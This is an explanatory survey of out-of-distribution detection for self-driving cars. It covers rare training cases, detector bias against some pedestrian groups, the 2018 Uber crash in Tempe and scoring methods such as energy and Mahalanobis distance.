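# Out-of-distribution detection in autonomous vehicles: accident prevention, driver over-reliance and failures on rare cases

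## What counts as an unfamiliar driving situation, and who must respond

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input is too unlike a machine-learning system's training data for the system's output to be reliable. Cars need it because the software that finds lanes, pedestrians and other vehicles learns from recorded driving, and no collection of recordings covers everything that can happen on a road. In situations the recordings don't cover, the software can be wrong and still report high confidence. A car that detects such a situation can slow down, stop, ask a remote operator for help or alert the person in the driving seat. Whether this prevents an accident depends on the detector, the car's response and, in cars that still need a driver, whether that driver is watching the road.

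### A crate on the motorway

A wooden crate falls off a lorry and comes to rest in the middle lane of a dry motorway in daylight. A car that steers and controls its own speed approaches at 120 km/h.

Engineers have traditionally split driving software into successive stages. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, lists perception, prediction and planning. A control stage then turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. In the perception stage, a network may assign every pixel of the camera image to one class from a fixed list. Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street scenes, has 19 such classes, none of them for crates. These networks have no explicit mechanism for unknown inputs and often give a wrong class with high confidence (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*).

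Suppose the network labels the crate as road. The prediction stage, which forecasts how other objects will move, then leaves it out. The planner picks a path straight down the apparently empty lane, and the controller follows it accurately. Every stage after perception works as intended, but with incorrect information. If the network labels the crate as a car instead, the prediction stage may forecast that it will move with the traffic, and the planner will keep a following distance from a stationary object.

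Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can help because it may return a solid shape in the lane however the camera network labels the object. But Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner note in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* that many lidar detectors also recognise only the classes in their training set. Newer "end-to-end" systems go directly from sensor data to driving actions. Xu and colleagues say the staged design is easier to interpret and debug. In the crate example, an engineer can find the mislabelled pixels in a staged system, whereas an end-to-end system may output only a bad trajectory.

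### What the crate differs from

Whether a driving situation is unfamiliar is judged against the training distribution, which Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) define in the usual statistical way in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. A training set consists of pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as an image and y is the correct answer. The pairs are samples from a distribution P_train(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination. On the road, inputs come from a distribution P_test. A distribution shift has occurred when P_test differs from P_train, as when a model trained on daytime images has to work at night.

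A model can also fail when P_test equals P_train because, as Sinha and colleagues stress, a finite training set may represent some inputs poorly. Suppose a crate turns up in ordinary motorway driving once in a million miles on average. A fleet that records a million miles has roughly a 37 percent chance of recording no crates, which would leave the model without an example to learn from.

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a new observation as a "corner case" when its probability under the collected data is close to zero. The label is therefore temporary. Once engineers add foggy images to the training set, fog stops being a corner case for that model, however rarely it occurs.

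Four kinds of unfamiliarity are easy to confuse. The crate is an example of one, an unknown kind of object. The image as a whole looks normal, but one small region fits no known class.

A lorry lying on its side is a known object in an unusual form. A sofa in a traffic lane is a known object in an unusual setting if the model's training data included sofas. Schmidt and colleagues observe that a known object in the wrong place acts like an unknown one if the model relies on location, but causes no difficulty otherwise.

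Glare, fog and dust can degrade the whole sensor input even when the road holds only ordinary cars. Bogdoll and colleagues cite experiments in which rain made lidar measurements sparser, noisier and weaker. A detector that searches for strange objects can miss this degradation because no single object is strange.

Unfamiliar behaviour by other road users may not be visible in any single image. In a still frame, a car reversing along the hard shoulder looks like any other car there. Detecting the behaviour requires a sequence of images, so the taxonomy in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks such scenarios as the hardest to detect. Schmidt and colleagues use a method that scores one sample at a time, and they leave these scenarios to future work.

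### Rare, unfamiliar and dangerous

Xu and colleagues at Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs with automated rules and found that 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent, met their criteria for unusual scenes. Human reviewers kept around 30 percent of those, or 0.03 percent of the total. Debris on the road was among the largest categories. The criteria select for difficulty as well as rarity, so the figure is a poor guide to how often something merely odd appears.

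A rare case is a situation that cars seldom encounter, so the training data may contain few or no examples of it. Rare cases aren't necessarily dangerous or unfamiliar to the model. For example, a carnival float parked at the kerb is rare, but a model will handle it as routine if its engineers sought out examples of floats for training.

Joining a motorway is an everyday manoeuvre, but it is unfamiliar to a system trained only on data from city streets. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* uses it as the example of a novel scenario with no raised risk of collision, although some slip roads may be riskier than that. The paper's example of a risky but familiar scenario is overtaking a cyclist, which is common and well covered in the data but has a real potential for collision.

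OOD detection can therefore prevent accidents only when something unfamiliar is also dangerous, like the crate. Even a perfect detector would flag a harmless new billboard but not the cyclist, who is a familiar hazard.

Terms in the literature do not distinguish between these properties. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review, reserves "critical scenario" for situations that could cause harm, but notes that other authors use "edge case" and "corner case" as synonyms. Schmidt and colleagues found that an earlier taxonomy counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the conditional-automation systems that BMW and Daimler offered worked only in traffic jams.

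"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) has no agreed definition. Shoeb and colleagues define an anomaly as a rare or unusual instance within a known distribution, such as an atypical type of vehicle, which the model may or may not classify correctly. They define an OOD object as one from a category wholly absent from training. Bogdoll and colleagues use "anomaly" and "corner case" interchangeably, and Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, count anomalies, novelties and outliers all as OOD. The choice of definition affects how to read a detector's results. Fog is not OOD under the narrow definition, so a detector can score very well on OOD objects and still be useless in fog. The more useful definition for accident prevention is the broad one, in which an input is OOD when it differs from the training data in a way that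 makes the model's output unreliable.

### Two reasons to be unsure

A network's prediction can be uncertain because its training data lacked relevant examples. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and more data of the right sort reduces it. A prediction can also be uncertain because the input is too noisy to determine the answer, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a few grainy pixels in a camera image might show a distant plank or a patch of tar, and more training images would not resolve which it is.

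Shoeb and colleagues give the standard decomposition:

H[Y | x, D] = I[Y; θ | x, D] + E[H[Y | x, θ]]

Here Y is the label, x the input, D the training data and θ the network's parameters. The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the prediction after averaging over the parameter settings that fit the training data. The middle term is the lack of knowledge, which appears as differences between the settings' predictions. The last term is the noise, which is the uncertainty within each setting's prediction.

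Suppose four networks trained on the same data must choose between "road" and "obstacle". For the grainy pixels, each network gives both labels a probability of 50 percent. The average is 50–50, which is an entropy of 1 bit, and all of it comes from noise. For the crate, two networks give "road" a probability of 100 percent and the other two give "obstacle" 100 percent. The average and the entropy are the same as before, but all of the entropy comes from disagreement between the networks. A detector that scores inputs only by total entropy cannot distinguish the two cases. The difference matters on the road because the grainy pixels will probably become clear as the car gets closer, while the crate may remain just as unfamiliar to the networks.

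The result is worse if all four networks predict "road" with near certainty, because both terms are then close to zero and neither gives a warning. Sinha and colleagues note that classification networks often make such confident errors on OOD data. Shoeb and colleagues add that even when the networks' predictions differ, the two kinds of uncertainty are strongly correlated in practice and hard to separate.

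### Who must act when the software cannot

Manufacturers limit the problem by restricting a driving system to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard on automation levels from the engineering body SAE International, gives the example of a feature that operates only on access-controlled motorways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and with good lane markings. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of a draft United Nations regulation, lists what manufacturers would have to describe, including geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users.

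An ODD is a written specification, and the training data may not cover all of it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its ODD, but the detector may also fail on a rare European sign that is inside the ODD and appears in only a few training images. The crate is a similar case. The road, weather and speed are all within limits, so checking them against the ODD would not reveal a problem.

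Someone or something then has to respond, and SAE International's levels of automation differ mainly in who that is.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who must act when the software cannot | What the crate demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, at all times | The driver, with or without a warning | The driver must notice it and brake or steer |
| 3, conditional automation | The car, within its ODD | The driver, after a takeover request | The car must detect it and either avoid it or alert the driver in time |
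| 4, driverless operation | The car, within its ODD | The car | The car must detect it and either avoid it or reach a safe stop |

The fallback is what happens when the system can no longer drive normally. At Level 3 the driver need not supervise but must be able to respond to an alert. SAE International compares this to hearing a telephone ring without having been watching it. At Level 4 the people on board are passengers and may be asleep. A remote assistant can still advise the car. In one of the SAE standard's examples, a driverless car stops for a large object in its lane, and a person looking through its cameras sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

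An undetected crate therefore becomes more serious as the level rises. At Level 2, an attentive driver can still see a crate that the detector missed and respond to it. At Level 3, a miss produces no takeover request, and the driver is allowed to look elsewhere. Because the levels describe assigned roles rather than actual behavior, a Level 2 driver who neglects the road is still the driver under the standard. Over-reliance on the automation can leave nobody watching at that level too.

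### Four links between detection and a crash avoided

Detection can prevent the collision only if the software flags the crate, chooses a suitable response, and carries it out or warns someone who can, all while there is still room to avoid the crate. Shoeb and colleagues remark that avoiding an animal requires a different manoeuvre from avoiding lost cargo, and a detector that reports only "unknown" does not identify which one is in the lane.

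Time is the tightest constraint. At 120 km/h the car covers 33 metres a second and needs about 93 metres to stop under firm braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the software flags the crate at 150 metres, 57 metres remain, or 1.7 seconds, in which to decide and begin braking. Automatic braking can begin in that time, but a takeover request alone would be too slow, so the car would have to brake for the crate itself. SAE International expects a Level 3 car to keep driving for at least several seconds after issuing a request, and at this speed the car would cover 167 metres in five seconds.

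The probabilities of the four links holding multiply. With invented figures, if each link holds 95 percent of the time given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain holds 81 percent of the time. Improving detection to 99 percent raises that to 85 percent. But if a driver has to respond, and trust in the better detector means they react properly in 88 percent of cases instead of 95, the total drops to 79 percent, and the car is less safe than it was with the poorer detector.

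## How gaps in training data lead to unsafe driving

A network whose training data included only a few crates may never learn to recognise one, yet its test scores can still be excellent. This happens because training minimises the average error across all examples, and a few crates barely affect that average.

### One frame in 100,000

Engineers train a network by adjusting its parameters until its average error over the training data is as small as they can get it. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write that average, called the empirical risk, as

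R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i)

Here f is the model, n is the number of training examples and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output f(x_i) gets further from the correct answer y_i. Every example has the same weight, 1/n, so a frame of empty motorway counts as much as a frame with a crate in the lane.

Suppose crates appear in 1 of every 100,000 frames. A training set of 1 million frames then holds about 10 crate frames, possibly all of the same crate. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong frame and 0 for a right one. A network that gets 99 percent of ordinary frames and all 10 crate frames right has an accuracy of 99.000 percent. If it misses the crate in all 10 frames, its accuracy falls by only 0.001 percentage points, to 98.999 percent. An adjustment that lost all 10 crate frames but corrected 11 ordinary ones would therefore lower the total loss.

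Real training uses a smoother loss that rises steeply for confident errors, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the loss on the frame is 9.2. Ten such frames add only 0.00009 to the average loss over a million frames. A large network may have the capacity to learn the correct answer for the crates without getting anything else wrong, so it won't necessarily fail, but correcting these errors would barely reduce the average loss.

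Test scores can also hide the problem. A test set of 10,000 randomly chosen frames has about a 90 percent chance of containing no crate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) makes the related argument that tests should concentrate on pedestrians close to the car rather than on distant people in a crowd on the pavement.

A fleet of cars can often meet an object that is rare in the training data. If crates appear in 1 frame in 100,000, a camera records 10 frames a second and each crate stays in view for five seconds, a car would meet one crate about every 139 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would meet about 72 crates a day.

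### No room for anything off the list

A classifier computes a score z_k for each class k on its list and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed classes, so it cannot assign any probability to the possibility that an object belongs to none of them. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on dogs and cats that is shown a fox.

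If the classes are road, car and person, and the crate's scores for them are 3, 1 and 0, the softmax gives "road" 84 percent, "car" 11 percent and "person" 4 percent. Scores of −7, −9 and −10 would give the same percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. The 84 percent therefore shows only that "road" fits better than the other two classes, and "road" may still fit the crate poorly.

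Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, usually have a background class in addition to their object classes. During training, anything the annotators left unlabelled counts as background, so if crates appear in the images without labels, the detector learns to ignore crates. Engineers can add an "other" class, but its training examples also come from a finite collection.

### How small steering errors build up

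Unlike a wrong label, which affects a single frame, a wrong driving action changes what the car sees next. This matters for planners trained to imitate human drivers. Human drivers mostly keep to the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. Once a small error causes such a drift, the planner has few relevant training examples to draw on and is more likely to make another error.

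Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose that a drive consists of T decisions, that each bad decision costs at most 1, and that the learned planner errs with probability ε in the situations human drivers get into. Then

J(learned) ≤ J(human) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of the drive. The square comes from the worst case, in which the car never recovers from its first error. An error at step t can then spoil all the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. Adding up ε(T − t + 1) over every step gives εT(T + 1)/2, which is never more than T²ε.

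If a car makes 10 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a million, the expected number of extra bad decisions over one minute (T = 600) is at most 0.36. The limit quadruples to 1.44 when the time doubles to two minutes, and reaches 36 over ten minutes. If the car recovered from every error immediately, the expected number over ten minutes would be 0.006.

Actual driving falls between those extremes, because the bound is an upper limit and many errors correct themselves. Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, later proposed DAgger, in which the learned planner drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, and engineers add those corrections to the training data. In favourable conditions, the total error then grows in proportion to T. But the planner has to get into trouble before anyone can correct it, which for cars is a reason to do this in simulation.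 Rare cases make the problem worse, since a late swerve around a crate can leave the car at an angle to the hard shoulder, and the recordings may contain no examples of that either.

### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) explain that more driving fills the gaps in training data slowly because dangerous events are rare and the situations in which they occur vary in a huge number of ways. They call this combination the "curse of rarity".

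At each step of training a network, the training program uses a small batch of data to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. If crates appear in 1 of every 100,000 frames, a batch of 1,000 frames has about a 1 percent chance of including at least one frame with a crate. In about 99 steps out of 100, the estimate therefore contains no information about crates, and in the remaining step, usually only one of the 1,000 frames shows a crate.

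Liu and Feng turn this into a theorem. They define the rarity of a set of critical events B as

r = −log₁₀ P(B)

so that events in 1 frame of 100,000 have a rarity of 5. They then compare the ordinary gradient estimate with one that sets the contribution of every non-critical frame to zero. Both are right on average, but the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 10^r times as large. For the crate that is a factor of 100,000, and the batches would have to be 100,000 times larger to make up for it.

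The theorem assumes that ordinary frames contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the size of a frame's gradient does not depend on whether the frame is critical. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly in practice. The first suits their own example, in which they train simulated traffic to challenge a self-driving car and the model learns almost nothing from uneventful driving. It suits a camera network less well, because such a network learns a lot about roads and shadows from ordinary frames. An event that is ten times less common gives ten times the variance, which Liu and Feng describe as growing "exponentially" with rarity because r, their measure of rarity, is a logarithm.

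According to Liu and Feng, common driving cases often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios only up to about a thousand to one. Some dangerous events are even rarer because they require many errors in a row. One misclassified frame may do no harm, but a long series of them can cause a crash.

Collecting more ordinary driving data does little to fix gaps in rare cases because it adds common and rare cases in the same proportion as before. Doubling the mileage doubles the number of examples of crates in the road, but it also doubles the number of examples of empty lanes, so the crates' share of the average error and of each training batch stays the same. The extra examples help somewhat, but if a crate appears once in a million miles, each new example takes about another million miles of driving to collect.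 As a system gets safer, it also produces fewer failures to learn from, so each one takes more miles to find.

### Which pedestrians the detectors miss

Training data can be sparse for some members of a class even when a network recognizes the class well overall. Street datasets contain thousands of pedestrians, but some kinds of pedestrians appear less often than others.

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) made an early study of how gaps in training data affect the detection of pedestrians with different skin tones. They used BDD100K, a set of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They sorted the pedestrians who appeared larger in the images into lighter and darker groups on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, which left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the validation images. They scored eight models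 on average precision, a measure that combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are wrong.

When a box had to overlap the correct one by 75 percent, the models averaged 67.1 percent for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 percent for darker-skinned people. When 50 percent was enough, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4 percent. The models therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. Finding the person matters more for emergency braking than drawing an accurate box. The sample was also small. Wilson and colleagues calculate that a sample of 100 people gives an estimate accurate only to within 17 points, which is more than the gap they measured. But they report the same pattern in the larger training set.

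In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a wider test of eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets. They measured the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find. In the paper's first version, the miss rate was 38.58 percent for darker-skinned people and 31.05 percent for lighter-skinned people. King's College London publicised the finding in a press release.

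That gap almost disappeared in the paper's later version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In the earlier version, two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced almost all of the gap. Each missed 38.78 percent of darker-skinned people, compared with 8.08 and 10.76 percent of lighter-skinned people. The average gap across the other six detectors was 0.24 points. In the later version, YOLOX misses slightly fewer darker-skinned than lighter-skinned people in dry weather, and the average gap for all eight detectors is 0.44 points.

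In both versions, the detectors missed children more often than adults. They missed 46.57 percent of children and 26.91 percent of adults in the first version, and 43.89 and 23.75 percent in the later one. Both versions also showed a difference between the sexes at night. In the first, the miss rates for women and men were almost identical by day, but at night the detectors missed 40.05 percent of women and 36.55 percent of men.

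It is less clear that missing data causes the gap between children and adults. Children were 591 of the 20,115 people whose age Li and colleagues labelled. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), a paper on detecting young pedestrians with thermal cameras, notes that the usual datasets lack age labels and often represent young people poorly. But children also look smaller in an image, and detectors miss small figures of any age more often. Li and colleagues removed up to 80 percent of the adults from the test images and the gap remained, so the ratio of adults to children in those images does not explain it. They did not retrain the detectors, so the check does not show whether more children in the training data would close the gap.

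Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, give another reason to doubt that a scarcity of training examples explains every detection failure. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a low confidence threshold, the detectors missed people seen from the side 6.3 percentage points more often than people seen from behind, and 3.0 points more often than people facing the car. A side view typically means that someone is crossing the road. Yet side views were slightly more common in the dataset than rear views (31.3 percent versus 30.1 percent). The detectors also missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent elbows, even though straight elbows were three times as common. The detectors were trained on other datasets, so these shares only roughly indicate how common each pose was in their training data.

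The choice of detector mattered much more than any of these poses. At the same threshold, Cascade R-CNN missed 5.63 percent of all pedestrians and MGAN missed 41.87 percent. Cascade R-CNN also had the smallest gaps between groups. All these studies test research detectors on single images, whereas a car can combine many frames and often has other sensors. The miss rates show where detection is weak, but crash rates can't be inferred from them.

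Widely used driving datasets, including KITTI, Cityscapes and the Waymo Open Dataset, do not separate pedestrians with mobility aids from those without (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, *PMMA*, 2026), so they cannot be used to measure how often a system misses wheelchair users. An earlier collection of more than 17,000 images does separate them, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that it covers only indoor settings such as hospitals.

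Liu and colleagues filmed about 28,000 frames outdoors, covering nine categories such as cane user, person in a wheelchair and person pushing an empty wheelchair. After training on this data, the best of seven detectors reached a mean average precision of 49.5 percent. Because this score also falls when a detector confuses one category with another or draws a loose box, it doesn't mean that the detector missed half the wheelchair users. The setting was in some ways easy and artificial, with graduate students playing the parts in a single car park and the camera on a four-metre pole rather than a car.

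Datasets also have geographic gaps. The images in these pedestrian tests come largely from European cities and a few places in the United States, and Li and colleagues found too few scenes with snow or fog to analyse. *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020), by Yan Wang and colleagues, showed that detectors that estimate the position and size of vehicles in three dimensions lost accuracy when used in a different country from the one they were trained in, mainly because American cars are larger. Once the researchers knew this, a simple correction for average car size recovered much of the loss.

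### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, but no crosswalk at that point. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account shows that the car sensed the hazard early but handled it badly.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 mph and first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. She was then roughly 110 metres away. Firm braking at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in about 34 metres.

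The software tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster in San Diego, quoted the reason from the NTSB's documents: "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." As she walked steadily across the road, the software repeatedly changed its label for her. Each time, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path and treated her as a new object.

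Uber's software identified the pedestrian as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. It was too late to stop, but firm braking from that moment would have slowed the car to about 24 mph. The car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking to soften an unavoidable collision, and relied on the operator to intervene. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking.

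The operator was looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Tempe police determined that she was watching an episode of *The Voice*. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

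People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, although the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is often described as a rare case. The gap was at least as much in the designers' assumptions about pedestrians as in the car's training data. More recordings of jaywalkers would not have been enough if the prediction software could not represent one. An OOD detector might have helped by treating the system's unstable classification of the pedestrian as a warning, provided that the car then slowed down.

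### Collecting and simulating rare cases

Engineers can search for rare scenes instead of waiting for their share of the data to grow. Xu and colleagues at Waymo built a long-tail dataset by keeping about 0.03 percent of the miles they searched, or roughly 1 mile in 3,300. If the search caught every instance of a case that appeared in 1 frame of 100,000, that case would appear in about 1 frame of 30 in the new dataset. An imbalance of a million to one would shrink to about 300 to one, which is within the range that Liu and Feng say existing methods can handle.

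But the search finds only what its rules describe. Tesla has proposed a less specific method called shadow mode, which compares what the software would have done with what the human driver did and flags the differences. Liu and Feng note that there are no details of it in the literature. Shadow mode would also miss a hazard that neither the driver nor the software detected.

Once rare examples are in the dataset, engineers can give them more weight in training. Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of darker-skinned pedestrians in the part of the loss that covers classification and box placement. Average precision at 75 percent overlap rose from 53.5 to 58.3 percent for darker-skinned pedestrians and from 59.8 to 63.4 percent for lighter-skinned pedestrians. A gap of about five points remained, and the results for darker-skinned pedestrians varied by about three points between training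 runs.

Additional training can also narrow one gap and widen another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose detector, on street pedestrians. At a high confidence threshold, its overall miss rate fell from 62.0 to 56.8 percent. The gap in miss rate between people standing with their legs together, who were missed more often, and people in a walking posture shrank from 12.6 to 6.8 percentage points. But the gap between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

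Simulation can produce dangerous events on demand, and its largest measured gains are in testing. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create hazards, using only safety-critical moments as training data. They reported that this made safety evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic. Faster testing exposes more failures, but developers still have to fix them. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) describes newer work on simulators built from "world models", networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop.

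The benefit depends on how realistic the simulation is. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate behaviour in a simulator can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues avoided artificial fog in their pedestrian study because laying a filter over a clear image leaves out much of what real fog does to a scene.

A third approach is to build models that need fewer examples. Liu and Feng observe that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, and suggest that models trained on large amounts of text and images could supply some of the general knowledge that driving data lacks. A model that has learned to recognise crates from other sources might not need training examples of crates on a motorway. These models can also describe things that aren't there, which Liu and Feng list as an open problem. They give no figures for how much any of these approaches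 would reduce crashes.

No training dataset can include every driving scene, because each scene combines many factors. A thousand kinds of object in 20 positions, 10 kinds of light, 10 kinds of weather and 50 road layouts make 100 million scenes. At 20 seconds each, that is 63 years of video. A model that generalises well needs only a fraction of these scenes, but engineers can't tell in advance which ones it needs.

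Companies can estimate how much their driving data has missed. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, that divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of observations. The result approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If a company has logged 10,000 rare encounters, and 300 of them were the only one of their kind, about 3 percent of its next rare encounters will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so the share may be higher when the cars move to a new city.

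## Detecting unfamiliar objects and scenes in sensor data

No dataset will cover every object, so a car needs to recognise, while driving, when something ahead, such as a crate, is unlike its training data. An OOD detector for camera images scores each pixel by how unfamiliar it is and flags those above a threshold. The main families of detector differ in how they calculate this score. The ones described here work on a single image or lidar scan. Detecting unfamiliar movement or unreliable plans requires other methods.

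### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually compare detectors by two figures, both calculated over pixels. At a given threshold, precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects, and recall is the share of unfamiliar pixels that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The precision-recall area is the area under the curve of precision against recall, or the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100 percent. Random guessing scores roughly the share of unfamiliar pixels in the data, which can be well below 1 percent.

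The second figure, the false positive rate at 95 percent recall (FPR95), is the share of familiar pixels that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones. If 500,000 pixels of an image show ordinary road, an FPR95 of 0.1 percent means 500 wrongly flagged pixels, and 20 percent means 100,000.

Both figures pool the pixels of all the test images, so a large object counts for more than a small one. Suppose the only unfamiliar objects in the images are a mattress that covers 9,600 pixels and a brick that covers 400. A detector that flags the whole mattress and none of the brick has a recall of 96 percent, so it can have a very low FPR95 without finding the brick.

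Shoeb and colleagues therefore also report a score that counts objects:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of objects found, FP the number of false regions and FN the number of objects missed. An object counts as found if the flagged region overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and the final score is averaged over several thresholds. In the example, one object is found and one is missed, which gives an F1 of 67 percent.

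Object scores can also hide small hazards, because the benchmarks discard any predicted region under 50 pixels. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a half-metre crate covers about 31 pixels at 150 metres. It reaches 50 pixels only when the car is within about 118 metres.

Shoeb and colleagues compare detectors on two benchmarks. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow, with 388 obstacles of 31 kinds. A filtered version of LostAndFound has 1,043 test images with 1,709 obstacles of seven kinds. Its lighting, cameras and location resemble those of Cityscapes, whose 19 classes define what counts as known in both benchmarks.

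### Scores from the network's own output

The oldest method, maximum softmax probability, treats a low probability for the most likely class as a sign of unfamiliarity. It should work if a network is less certain about objects that fit none of its classes. But softmax discards the overall level of the network's raw class scores, or logits.

The energy score keeps that information:

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

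Here z_k is the logit for class k, and T is the temperature, a constant set to 1 below. Higher energy means a less familiar input.

A network with the classes road, car and person might output logits of (10, 5, 0) for a patch of empty tarmac and (5, 0, −5) for a crate. Both sets of logits give softmax probabilities of 99.3 percent for road, 0.7 percent for car and less than 0.01 percent for person, so no threshold on the softmax probability could separate the two. The energies are −10.007 for the tarmac and −5.007 for the crate, so an energy threshold of −7 would flag only the crate.

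Softmax can also make a familiar object look strange if it fits two classes. A van with logits of 10 for "car", 10 for "truck" and 0 for "person" has a maximum probability of 50 percent, so it appears less familiar than the crate. Its energy is −10.69, which correctly places it with the tarmac. MaxLogit, a simpler score that uses only the largest logit, also ranks all three correctly.

In tests by Shoeb and colleagues on a modern network, MaxLogit reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 60.2 percent on LostAndFound, compared with 36.9 percent for a score based on how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread. On SegmentMeIfYouCan, both reached 42.7 percent.

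These scores need no retraining and almost no extra computation. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025) note in their survey *From Pixel to Mask* that a carmaker can apply them even to a network from an outside supplier. However, ordinary training does nothing to keep the logits low for objects outside the list. If the crate's planks resemble a road surface closely enough to produce a logit of 10, the energy score fails too. Typical logits also differ between classes, so a single threshold may suit roads but not bicycles. One remedy is to subtract the class's average logit from each logit and divide the result by the class's standard deviation.

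### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data. In the earlier example, four such networks disagreed about the crate, which marked it as unfamiliar. Dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network by running it several times and switching off a different random set of its internal units each time. Ten networks or ten runs take about ten times the computation of one.

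Both methods still miss mistakes that all the networks or runs make confidently, and a score based on total entropy still does not distinguish noise from unfamiliarity. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, the ensemble had an area of only 1.1 percent on SegmentMeIfYouCan, compared with 15.7 percent for maximum softmax.

### Distance from the training data

Before a network chooses a class, it converts each part of the image into a list of numbers called features. Distance methods compare these features with those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance to class c is

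d_c(f) = √((f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c))

where f is the feature list, μ_c is the average for the class and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class. Dividing by the variation matters because some features vary a lot in ordinary driving. A feature that lies 3 units from the average is 1 standard deviation away if road pixels typically vary by 3 units, but 6 standard deviations away if they vary by 0.5.

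The formula assumes that each class forms one smooth cluster, which is doubtful for a class such as road, which includes both wet asphalt and dry cobbles. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this assumption by measuring the distance to the closest stored training example, but they have to store and search many examples. PixOOD, a detector that does well on road obstacles, reduces these to 1,000 typical examples, or prototypes, per class. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the detector combines the distance to the nearest prototype with the network's class score, and flags a patch if the two values together are implausible for every known class.

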